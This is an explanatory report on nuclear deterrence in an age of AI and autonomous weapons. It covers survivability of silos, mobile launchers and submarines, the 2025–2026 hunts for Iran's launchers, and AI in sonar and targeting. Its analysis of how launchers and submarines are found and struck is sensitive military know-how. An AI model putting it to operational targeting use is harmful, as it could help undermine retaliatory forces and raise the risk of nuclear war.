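# Nuclear strategy under autonomous weapons: strategic stability, preemption and the US president's launch authority

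## What keeps two nuclear powers from striking first?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The threat works only if a state can still retaliate after being struck first, and since the 1950s strategists have worried about inventions that might take that ability away. Their latest worry is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and the sensors and software that find the targets. How serious the danger is depends on both the machines and the people who would have to react to them, especially in the United States, where the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent.

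### The second strike

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second". This is now usually called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. At the time, many Western politicians and journalists assumed that neither side would dare to attack once both had hydrogen bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles could not make it sane to attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never leave the ground. Even at ten separate sites, in shelters strong enough to stand at the lip of a bomb crater, the chance of one surviving was on the order of one in a million.

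Wohlstetter argues that a retaliatory force must clear six hurdles. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms. It must survive the attack, and its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and transmit the order. Its weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these hurdles cannot retaliate effectively, and the attacker, who chooses when to strike, can look for the one where the force is weakest.

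A first strike usually targets the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system, which is called counterforce, while a retaliatory strike usually targets cities. Cities are large and easily damaged, and they don't move, so a few surviving warheads can threaten them, even on old, inaccurate missiles. Counterforce requires many accurate warheads and up-to-date knowledge of where the targets are. Its extreme form is the disarming strike, which is meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate to any serious extent.

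How much damage a country must threaten to deter an attack is a matter of judgement. Rowen (1959), writing with Wohlstetter in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, asked whether the United States could deter a war by guaranteeing "small damage" to Soviet cities, and gave ten million dead as the example. A small force of mobile missiles might be enough if that threat is sufficient, but deterrence needs much more if a determined enemy would accept the loss.

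### Stability, preemption and prevention

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power sees a need to strike first or to race for more arms. Crisis stability is the part that concerns the pressure to strike first during a crisis. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Wohlstetter's essay and a 1959 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, "Surprise Attack and Disarmament", as the early statements of the idea, and admits that it is much clearer in the abstract than in particular cases. In Horowitz's version, two rivals in a stable relationship may still go to war, but only because one has decided that a core interest requires it.

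Preemption is striking first in the belief that the other side is about to attack. A state attacks preventively when it does not believe an attack is imminent but expects to be in a worse position later. The difference matters for new technology because a leader who preempts is reacting to a warning or intelligence report that may be wrong, while a preventive attack responds to a trend, such as a rival's steady progress in tracking submarines, that the leader may have judged correctly.

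Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how two rational sides could be driven to preempt as each one's fear feeds the other's. Two years later, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he called for forces so secure and numerous that a government can safely doubt an alarm. The enemy, knowing this, also has less reason to be nervous.

### How nuclear forces survive an attack

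Missiles in silos can survive an attack because the silos are hard to destroy and there are many of them. A silo is a reinforced underground tube in a location rivals know, so an attacker has to land an accurate warhead close to each one. Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, reasoned from the number of missiles a defender must have left after an attack. Suppose that number is 100, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. Against 200 missiles, the attacker must fire 200 to reduce the expected survivors to 100. Against 400, it must fire two at each, or 800, and against 800, it must fire three at each, or 2,400. A treaty that allows both sides more missiles can therefore be safer than one that allows few.

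Multiple warheads undermine this calculation. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, point out that one missile carrying several separately targetable warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. The side that shoots first then gains an advantage, and leaders with valuable missiles in silos may feel pressure to use them early.

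Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 320 new missile silos, roughly three kilometres apart, in three desert fields in northern China. The Pentagon thinks more than 100 of them hold missiles, though Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who could not tell the full silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all.

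Bombers survive an attack by taking off, and a leader can call them back, but they spend most of their time parked. Wohlstetter found that American bombers in the mid-1950s flew about 31 hours a month, or four percent of the time, although many people believed that a third of the force was always airborne. Russian bombers today do not normally carry nuclear weapons. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven of Russia's Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, according to the notes to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by Kristensen and colleagues.

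A mobile launcher, or transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It survives by moving or hiding. Because China has launchers in tunnels across vast mountain areas, Kristensen and colleagues judge that even a large nuclear power could not stop it from retaliating with at least some missiles. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) rates North Korea's launchers as highly survivable "once dispersed to the field", but a launcher still in its garrison is vulnerable because its location is known.

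Missile submarines, called SSBNs if nuclear-powered, survive by hiding. Here too, the number at sea matters more than the size of the fleet. 38 North repeats a rule of thumb that one boat is on patrol for every three in the fleet. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* reports that around 2021, four or five of the 12 operational American missile submarines were on constant alert in their patrol areas. Submarines must be quiet to stay hidden. North Korea's existing ones are far too noisy to evade American and South Korean anti-submarine forces, and 38 North expects that any new ones would have to stay near the coast, protected by other forces.

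### Who relies on what

Public estimates of these forces come mostly from the Nuclear Notebook, a series by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The researchers use satellite images, official statements and leaks, and their estimates are uneven. For China, Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. The launcher figures below for Russia and China are sums from the Notebook's tables, with the Chinese figure taken from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The American launcher figures come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the North Korean ones from 38 North.

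| | Warheads in military stockpile | Intercontinental missile launchers: silos | Intercontinental missile launchers: mobile | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,700 | 400 | none | 14 |
| Russia | about 4,400 | 126 | 198 | 13 |
| China | about 620 | 343, many perhaps empty | 132 | 6 |
| North Korea | about 60 | none known | at least 10 missiles | none operational |

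The United States relies most on submarines to carry its deployed warheads. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 1,770 warheads deployed. In 2024, when the total was the same, Kristensen and colleagues estimated that roughly 970 were on submarines, 400 on silo missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 in Europe. Russia relies most on land-based missiles, which carry an estimated 892 deployed warheads, compared with 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*). China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the launchers, with perhaps 34 mounted at any time. North Korea depends on trucks, most of which carry shorter-range missiles that could also hold conventional warheads.

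Better tracking would therefore worry different governments depending on what it could find. Better tracking of vehicles on land would worry North Korea most, but also Russia and China considerably. Better tracking of submarines would worry the United States and Britain. Britain keeps at least one submarine on patrol at all times and will have no other nuclear force until its new aircraft arrive in the 2030s.

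No treaty now limits US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. The last one, New START, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its own counting rules and expired in February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, but Washington refused, calling the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will observe the limits for now. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, found that talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, after those six months had passed.

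Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that Donald Trump wants a nuclear arms treaty among the US, Russia and China, but that China resists. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. That agreement did not limit the number of weapons. Some older rules remain in force, such as the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's deployed arsenal could grow by up to 60 percent if it loaded every launcher it has. They estimate that this would take hours or days for bombers, months for submarines and several years for land-based missiles.

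### Warning and command

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead lands. It lets silo missiles survive without relying on hardened silos, because they have left before the warheads arrive. The United States and Russia have kept this option for decades and insist that it is stabilising. They own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda count as being on high alert. The Pentagon believes that China is moving the same way, with early-warning satellites and drills. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander immediately ordered a launch. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure, since a country could want fast-firing missiles without planning to fire on warning alone. The practice is dangerous because warning systems make errors. In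 *The strategy of conflict* Schelling observed that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and that for a given amount of money, reducing the risk of one mistake increases the risk of the other.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of sensors, communication links, people and procedures that warns of attack and carries launch orders. Missiles that survive an attack are useless if no order reaches them, so an attacker who cannot find the missiles may try to cut the links. States have different procedures for ordering a launch. Kristensen and colleagues believe that an order from Putin needs the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. Analysts describe six stages of alert in China, the last being a formal order from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Many NC3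 systems already use AI. Given the secrecy, Kristensen and Korda assume that it is mainly used for supporting tasks such as predicting maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring.

### Sensing, weapons and advice

Autonomous sensing, autonomous weapons, and software that advises commanders affect different parts of the nuclear balance, but writing about "AI and nuclear weapons" often groups them together.

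In autonomous sensing, machines collect and analyze sensor data to find, identify and follow targets with little human work. This could affect whether a retaliatory force survives a first strike. Horowitz describes drones that watch mobile launchers for long periods, seabed sensors at the narrow passages submarines must use, and algorithms that combine the results almost in real time. He also gives reasons for doubt, including that a launcher may move before a missile arrives. The same pattern recognition could be used for early warning, where it might detect a launch sooner and give a leader more time to think. But its developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks because there is no record of real ones, and nobody could be sure how it would behave in an actual attack.

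Autonomous weapons could affect the nuclear balance even without carrying nuclear warheads. Large numbers of them might attack launchers or command posts, or speed up a conventional war so much that a government fears losing before it can make any decisions. Horowitz expects that fear to make launch on warning more attractive, along with pre-delegation, which authorizes subordinates in advance to launch under stated conditions. Uncrewed craft could also carry nuclear weapons. Russia has announced one such craft, the Poseidon torpedo, though its readiness is disputed. An American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he preferred a "man in the loop", and the new US B-21 was planned with a crew. An uncrewed vehicle is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense only if it also selects its own target.

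Software that advises commanders sorts reports, estimates what the enemy is doing and may suggest a response, but it does not find submarines or fire at them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a 2026 collection of essays, says such tools could help leaders pick out real signals in a crisis and so avoid misjudgement. It also warns of invented facts and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

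In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. This popular safeguard covers only the decision to launch. It doesn't stop either country from using machines to hunt the other's submarines, so a government could lose confidence in its deterrent even if humans made every launch decision. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. If he is right, a state that gets better at finding its rival's submarines can lead that rival to automate its nuclear forces in riskier ways.

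## Can autonomous sensing find mobile missiles?

Russia, China and North Korea depend to some degree on keeping their mobile launchers hidden. So does Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but has fought two wars since June 2025 against air forces that hunted its launchers. Those wars are the best recent evidence on whether modern sensors can find mobile launchers.

### The targeting chain

To destroy a launcher, an attacker must complete six steps in order. A sensor must detect something, such as a shape in a radar image, heat from an engine or a radio signal. An analyst or a program must identify it as a launcher and not a fuel lorry. If the launcher drives off, the attacker must follow it. Someone must pass its location to an aircraft, drone or missile crew within range, and the weapon must hit. The attacker must then confirm the result. Without confirmation, it has to strike again or risk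 leaving a working launcher behind.

Small failure rates build up along a chain like this. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each of four steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. For six steps it is 53 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of completing all six, the attacker would need a success rate above 98 percent at each.

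Following a mobile launcher is hard because the area it could be in grows quickly once it is out of sight. A launcher that drives away at 40 km/h just after a satellite has passed could be up to 20 kilometres away in any direction half an hour later, which is an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, so after five minutes it would be only 35 square kilometres. Roads reduce the search area, since a heavy truck cannot cross most terrain. But half an hour is also roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, so an attacker who knew the launcher's exact location when firing might still miss it.

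An attacker with nuclear weapons could try to cover the whole area. If one warhead wrecked every vehicle within three kilometres, covering the larger circle would take at least 45 warheads. The smaller circle is only slightly bigger than the area one warhead would cover. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a study for a US think tank, Bracken (2020) writes that until recently massive barrages were almost the only way to destroy moving targets.

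AI helps most with identifying and following mobile launchers. Drones and satellites produce far more images than people can look at, and software can pick out the few that might show a launcher. It can also work out that a radar image, a drone video and an intercepted phone signal all come from the same vehicle, so that one sensor can take over when another loses sight of it. Software can also speed up a strike by working out which aircraft is closest and sending it the coordinates.

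Software does much less for the other steps. It cannot keep a drone over territory where air defences would shoot it down, or make a bomb penetrate a mountain. It can compare images from before and after a strike, but those images show little if the target was underground.

### The case that concealment is eroding

The best-known version of this argument is *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, which Horowitz cites on the threat to mobile launchers. Lieber and Press argue that computers have undermined hardening and hiding, because weapons are now accurate enough to destroy hardened targets and remote sensing is good enough to find hidden ones. Drones are especially useful against mobile launchers because they can stay over an area, while most satellites pass over it and leave a gap between passes when a launcher can move.

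Bracken puts more weight on combining sensors. In the Cold War, satellites passed overhead intermittently, reconnaissance flights were cumbersome and agents reported rarely. Today an attacker can "touch" the same target repeatedly with drone video, satellites, security cameras, mobile phone tracking, hacked computers and informers. Bracken does not expect any one of these to be enough, and he compares the hunt to Uber, which combined a phone network, a digital map and a payment system into one service. AI would point the sensors, find targets in the data and pass them to hypersonic missiles and other weapons. He expects rapid progress because most of the components come from commercial technology.

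Much of this was a forecast, and outsiders cannot easily check it because, as Bracken acknowledges, every country keeps its plans for such programmes highly secret. He also expects North Korea to build a system for hiding its missiles as the United States builds one for finding them, so the outcome depends on which side improves faster.

Horowitz accepts that AI could improve tracking but doubts that it makes a mass attack on launchers practical. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, perhaps across a very large country, send all the locations to the weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. Horowitz thinks that assuming tracking and striking will happen simultaneously and in real time "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies". The defender would also be trying to hide the launchers, unless the attack came with no warning at all. He concludes that so much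 could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate.

Lieber, Press and Bracken argue that attackers can find launchers much more often than before, while Horowitz argues that attackers cannot count on destroying a whole force at one moment. Both claims can be true. Deterrence depends on how many misses an attacker would tolerate, and on whether the misses would come one at a time or all together. A jammed data link could make an attacker lose track of dozens of launchers at once, and a calculation that multiplies independent chances of hitting each launcher leaves out that risk.

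### Tunnels, decoys and disguise

Iran keeps many of its launchers in what it calls missile cities, networks of tunnels deep inside mountains. Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile defence programme, told the Financial Times that the crews inside are "very safe" (*The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews*, reprinted in The Irish Times). Some sites have their own launch pads, but most launchers have to leave through a limited number of entrances, where they are vulnerable to an enemy who knows the locations and waits outside. An August 2026 analysis on Real Clear Defense treats the limited number of launchers coming out of these bases as a major weakness for Iran in both wars.

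Dispersing and disguising launchers avoids that problem. During the 2026 war, Iran hid some in barns, in thickets and under bridges. But the crews still needed missiles, and the trucks delivering them from the bases gave clues to where the launchers were. North Korea has turned logging trucks into launchers, which makes them harder to tell from civilian traffic.

Decoys make the identifying and confirming steps harder. An attacker may waste a bomb on a dummy launcher, and dummies also leave the attacker unsure how many real launchers remain. Software that recognises launchers learns from examples, so a good enough copy may fool it too. Combining sensors should help, since a dummy that looks right in a photograph may give off no engine heat or radio signals. Fooling several sensors at once requires a more expensive decoy.

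### From the Scud hunt to June 2025

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and US and allied aircraft spent weeks looking for them. Pilots reported destroying many launchers, but a survey that the US Air Force commissioned after the war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher writing for the think tank CEPA, describes the results as limited both in that war and in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

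Hoffmann thinks that changed in June 2025, when Israel fought Iran for 12 days. He calls Israel's air campaign arguably the first in which an air force hit mobile launchers "at scale". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*, a study of air and missile defence in the war, reports that a few days into the war, Israel claimed that it controlled the air and had destroyed 120 launchers.

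The study attributes much of the result to Iran's weak air defences. Israel had begun attacking them more than a year before the war, starting with a radar for one of Iran's Russian-made S-300 batteries, and destroyed more early-warning radars when the war began. Israeli aircraft could then hit launchers as they came out of their tunnels and bomb the entrances, trapping others inside. Iran still fired about 500 missiles, of which roughly 50 to 60 got through. But none of its salvos was as large as the one in October 2024, and smaller salvos were easier for Israel's defences to handle.

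### How the 2026 hunt worked

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed on 7 April. The Irish Times describes how drones hunted Iran's mobile missile launchers during the first week. Before leaving the tunnel, a crew of perhaps five to ten loaded the missile and entered navigation and weather data, which took at least an hour. At a launch site they had prepared and practised on, they could set up, raise and fire the missile in as little as 10 minutes. At a roadside or in a field, they had to steady the truck and redo the calculations, which could take up to 30 minutes longer and gave the drones more time to find them.

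Firing a missile revealed an Iranian crew's position even if nobody had spotted the crew before. Satellites picked up the heat of the launch and relayed the coordinates to drones, fighter jets or American missile units in the Gulf, while the crew tried to pack up and hide a vehicle up to 20 metres long. The attackers also seem to have blocked some tunnel entrances to force crews to use the ones under surveillance.

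This worked well at first. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said drones were catching launchers "as they are emerging from the tunnels". Hoffmann credits drones flying over Iran almost unopposed, and probably prewar intelligence on bases and the routes launchers would take. If he is right about the intelligence, the attackers did not have to search the whole country.

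Later reports describe a less successful hunt. In *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*, a CNN report from early April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues cite sources who said the tunnels were a main reason so many launchers had survived. Two of the sources also said crews were firing and moving away before anyone could track them. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong".

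Iran also reopened the tunnels faster than the attackers expected. US intelligence reports described Iranians digging out bombed bunkers and using them again within hours, according to *Iran said restoring bombed missile bunkers within hours after being struck*, a Times of Israel article reprinted by QOSHE. They used bulldozers and dump trucks, according to another CNN report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Timur Kadyshev, who studies Iran's missiles at the University of Hamburg, told CNN that Iran had been preparing for this kind of war for 20 years.

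The attackers knew where these bases were but didn't have enough of the right bombs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article from 12 May, reports that the Pentagon had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China and North Korea. Commanders therefore sealed many of the entrances instead of trying to destroy whole sites, "with mixed results". By early May, Iran had regained at least partial access to about 90 percent of its underground missile facilities.

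### How many launchers Iran lost

The published figures seem to contradict each other. On 11 March, Israel's military chief, Eyal Zamir, said that about two-thirds of the launchers had been destroyed (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*). Two months later, a US official said that Iran still had about three-quarters of its mobile launchers. The Washington Post reported that figure in an article about a CIA analysis, but attributed it to the official, not the analysis (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026, *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months*). Other estimates appeared in between, including those in *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg, and *US Intelligence* (Kyiv Post), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

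| Reported in 2026 | Whose estimate | Launchers Iran still had | Treatment of damaged or buried launchers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Israeli military | about a third (160 of 500) | counted as lost | Vilches Arguello |
| 13 March | two Western assessments | about 40% | not stated | The Express Tribune |
| early April | US intelligence | about half | buried ones may count as intact | Britzky and colleagues |
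| early April | Israeli military | 20–25% | buried ones counted as lost | Britzky and colleagues |
| 11 April | US and Israeli officials | less than half | those blocked underground counted as lost | Kyiv Post |
| 7 May | a US official | about 75% of mobile launchers | not stated | Strobel and colleagues |
| 12 May | US intelligence | about 70% of mobile launchers | not stated | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

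Most of the gap probably comes from launchers that were damaged or trapped. Israeli officials divided their two-thirds into one-third destroyed and one-third too damaged to use. Israel also counted launchers trapped in tunnels as lost, which makes sense for a commander estimating how many missiles might arrive that night. But even in April, US and Israeli officials believed that Iran could repair or dig out many launchers, and the ceasefire gave it time to do so.

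On this reading, Israel and the United States may have roughly agreed on how many launchers were permanently destroyed. Israel's March breakdown listed about a third as destroyed, and the American figures from May imply that Iran had lost 25 to 30 percent. The comparison is rough because Israel counted both fixed and mobile launchers, out of a total it put at 470 or 500 at different times, while the May figures cover only mobile ones. Israel and the United States also kept bombing for almost four weeks after 11 March, which should have raised the number destroyed.

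Decoys add to the uncertainty. US intelligence could not be sure how many launchers the strikes had destroyed, because some of the targets may have been decoys.

In November, seven months after the ceasefire, the United States still could not say with much precision what it had destroyed. Estimates from that month were of missiles instead of launchers, and they were no more exact. Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts Iran's stockpile at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, the top of which matches the highest prewar estimate. US agencies have low confidence in that range because they have trouble tracking how many missiles are in storage or ready to fire, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). A Western official told Bloomberg that at least 1,700 were left, and an intelligence estimate put production at about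 50 a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes*.

### Suppressing fire and destroying launchers

The Pentagon preferred to measure success by the drop in Iranian fire. On 19 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that ballistic missile attacks on US forces were down 90 percent. Iran did fire fewer missiles, with launches at the United Arab Emirates falling from as many as 165 ballistic missiles on the first day of the war to seven on the following Thursday.

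But Iran could have fired less for reasons other than losing launchers. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, suggested in March that Iran might be saving launchers by firing missiles less often and using more drones. The Israeli figures fit that explanation, since the share of launchers reported destroyed rose only from 60 percent to about two-thirds in a week of heavy bombing. US officials later said Iran wanted to keep as much of its missile force as possible for the rest of the war and afterwards. Hoffmann also points to damage to Iran's command system, which left small units firing on orders given in advance and made large coordinated salvos difficult.

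Iran's rate of missile fire also stopped declining. In mid-March Iran was launching about 21 ballistic missiles a day at targets in the Gulf, and in early April it was still launching 15 to 30 a day across the region.

In a conventional war, suppression can be enough, because if launchers stay underground, fewer missiles arrive together and the defender's interceptors can handle them. Israel reported stopping 92 percent of the missiles heading for populated areas and important infrastructure. Still, 12 missiles with large conventional warheads hit populated areas, and more than 30 others scattered cluster bombs over them.

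No government could call its defence successful if twelve nuclear warheads hit populated areas. An attacker trying to suppress a nuclear force would therefore have to stop nearly every launch for as long as any launcher survived.

### Why Iran is an imperfect test

Iran's missiles were in some ways easier to hunt than a nuclear-armed rival's would be. The forces hunting them controlled the air, so drones could circle over tunnel entrances for days. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's study, repeating this against China seems infeasible. China has 250 launchers just for the intermediate-range missiles that can reach Guam, and its forces are more advanced than Iran's. North Korea may be more exposed than China, since the study rates its air defences as no better than Iran's.

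The attackers also had more than five weeks. If each attempt has a 66 percent chance of completing the chain, a launcher has a 34 percent chance of surviving one attempt but only a 4 percent chance of surviving three independent attempts. Against a nuclear power, an attacker might get only one attempt before the surviving launchers fired, and it would be much less likely to destroy an entire arsenal at once than a single launcher.

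Iran's missiles were conventional, so its crews had to fire many of them to do serious damage. Each launch revealed a launcher's position, and each reload needed a truck. A nuclear force might fire only once, and destroying the empty launcher after satellites detected the launch would not stop the missile.

The job was also harder than it might be for a nuclear attacker. The Pentagon was rationing its bunker-busters, while a nuclear attacker could hit tunnel entrances much harder and would not need to locate a moving launcher so precisely. Iran had also prepared for such a war for decades, and some nuclear-armed states may have fewer tunnels or less practice at digging them out. Iran's high survival rate therefore does not prove that every mobile force is safe.

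The wars also don't show how much AI contributed. The Irish Times credits the early successes to drones, satellites and aircraft, and Hoffmann credits them to drones and pre-war intelligence, but neither estimates how much of the searching software did. Better software might have found more of the launchers hidden in barns or recognized more of the decoys. It would not have helped the attackers reach the other launchers, which were sheltered under rock, and the attackers already knew that many of them were there.

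## Can autonomous systems find missile submarines?

Cameras and radar, which could detect Iran's launchers once they left their tunnels, cannot detect a submarine at depth, because seawater blocks radar almost completely and lets light through for a couple of hundred metres at best. Low-frequency sound travels much further, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly, stays deep and makes very little noise, which is why most strategists consider it the hardest nuclear force to destroy. In 2009 a British missile submarine, HMS Vanguard, and a French one, Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

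### What gives a submarine away

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of machinery and propellers. It doesn't reveal the listener, but it gives only a direction, so the listener has to move and take more bearings to find the distance. Its range depends heavily on the water, since temperature and depth bend sound and the seabed absorbs it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, a study of American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines, cites measurements near the Chinese island of Hainan, where a small change in direction could alter the loss of sound by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer.

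Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it works even on a silent submarine. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the sender can hear the echo, so it can leave before the sender detects it. Some navies therefore put the transmitter in one place and silent receivers in others, so that a submarine cannot tell where the receivers are.

A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to double its range. A moving submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface, where satellite radar might detect it. Lidar, which measures the reflections of laser pulses, could in principle detect the hull itself from above.

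| Method | Range against a submerged submarine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed microphones | 5–63 km if it is slow, 50–90 km if fast | Chinese navy model |
| Microphones towed by a ship | 1–6 km if it is slow, 3–49 km if fast | Chinese navy model |
| Active sonar, Yellow Sea | typically 3.5–5 km | analysis of measured sea conditions |
| Magnetic detector | about 1 km | published analysis |
| Quantum magnetic detector | 6 km | claim, not demonstrated in operation |
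| Satellite radar | no reliable range for a slow, deep submarine | simulations |

These figures come from the research that Stefanick reviews. By the cube rule, extending a magnetic detector's range from one kilometre to six would require it to be about 216 times as sensitive. Horowitz (2026) reports in *China's Undersea Strategy* that Chinese researchers have tested a quantum detector carried by a drone, but adds that tracking submarines this way would require a huge network of sensors.

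### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can help with all of these methods. It can pick a submarine's propeller out of shipping noise, tell a hull's echo from the seabed's, and look for a faint wake among ordinary waves. It can also combine weak signals from several sensors and steer underwater drones.

An autonomous system searching for submarines faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the warning systems that Schelling described. A network that tested a million patches of sea every hour and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would report 240 false contacts a day, in an area that may contain five missile submarines. Neural networks improve some sonar tasks, but Stefanick found that the published ones still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Above a certain density of false contacts, tracking software can also lose its targets, even with unlimited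 computing power.

In the most publicised Chinese result, from August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described software that combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with the sea's temperature and salinity. Chen's *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%* reported that only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape it, but DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) points out that this figure came from computer simulations. A simulated sea contains only the noise and decoys that its programmers put in. The system also relies on buoys that helicopters must first drop near the submarine. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now.

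Another Chinese team tested software that helps torpedoes tell submarines from decoys. It was right 92.2 percent of the time on average in early tests, according to The Defense Post's *China’s AI Torpedo Tech Claims to See Through Submarine Decoys*. But decoys may greatly outnumber submarines, in which case most of the objects it identified as submarines could be decoys. For example, if the software were equally accurate on both and faced five submarines and 100 decoys, it would identify about five submarines and eight decoys as submarines.

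AI can also help submarines hide. Wong reported in *PLA Navy drill uses AI to trim warship’s magnetic field* that a team in a Chinese navy exercise used AI to reduce a frigate's magnetic field. State media said AI made the process 60 percent more efficient and expected submarines to benefit too.

### From one contact to a whole fleet

Detecting a submarine as it passes through a narrow strait is the easiest task. The Chinese navy model in the table was of the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre gap between Japanese islands that connects the East China Sea to the Pacific. If each seabed array can hear a slow submarine up to 63 kilometres away, two arrays cover the strait. If the range is only five kilometres, covering it takes 25. In real operations during the Cold War, the US Navy was good at detecting Soviet submarines as they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

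A submarine's detected position soon goes out of date, though, as a mobile launcher's does. After a day at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of open water, so the side hunting it has to follow it for weeks.

The United States also tracked Soviet missile submarines. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count" of them and know where each one was. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, could follow the Soviet submarines because the American ones were quieter and could speed up without being heard. A follower that lacks both advantages cannot rely on bearings alone for long. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large lead in quietness over Russia or China.

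Threatening a whole fleet at the same time is much harder still. Stefanick illustrates this with five missile submarines, each patrolling its own zone of 600,000 square kilometres. He generously assumes that the hunters know the zones, detect everything within 10 kilometres, never get a false alarm and are never attacked. Two attack submarines search each zone at 10 km/h. Each sweeps a strip 20 kilometres wide, or 200 square kilometres an hour, so the pair needs 1,500 hours, about 63 days, to cover the zone once.

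That would be enough to find a submarine that stayed still. A moving one can move into water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it after *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63). Reaching 95 percent takes about 180 days. The chance of finding all five is about 10 percent after 60 days and 0.95⁵, or 77 percent, after 180.

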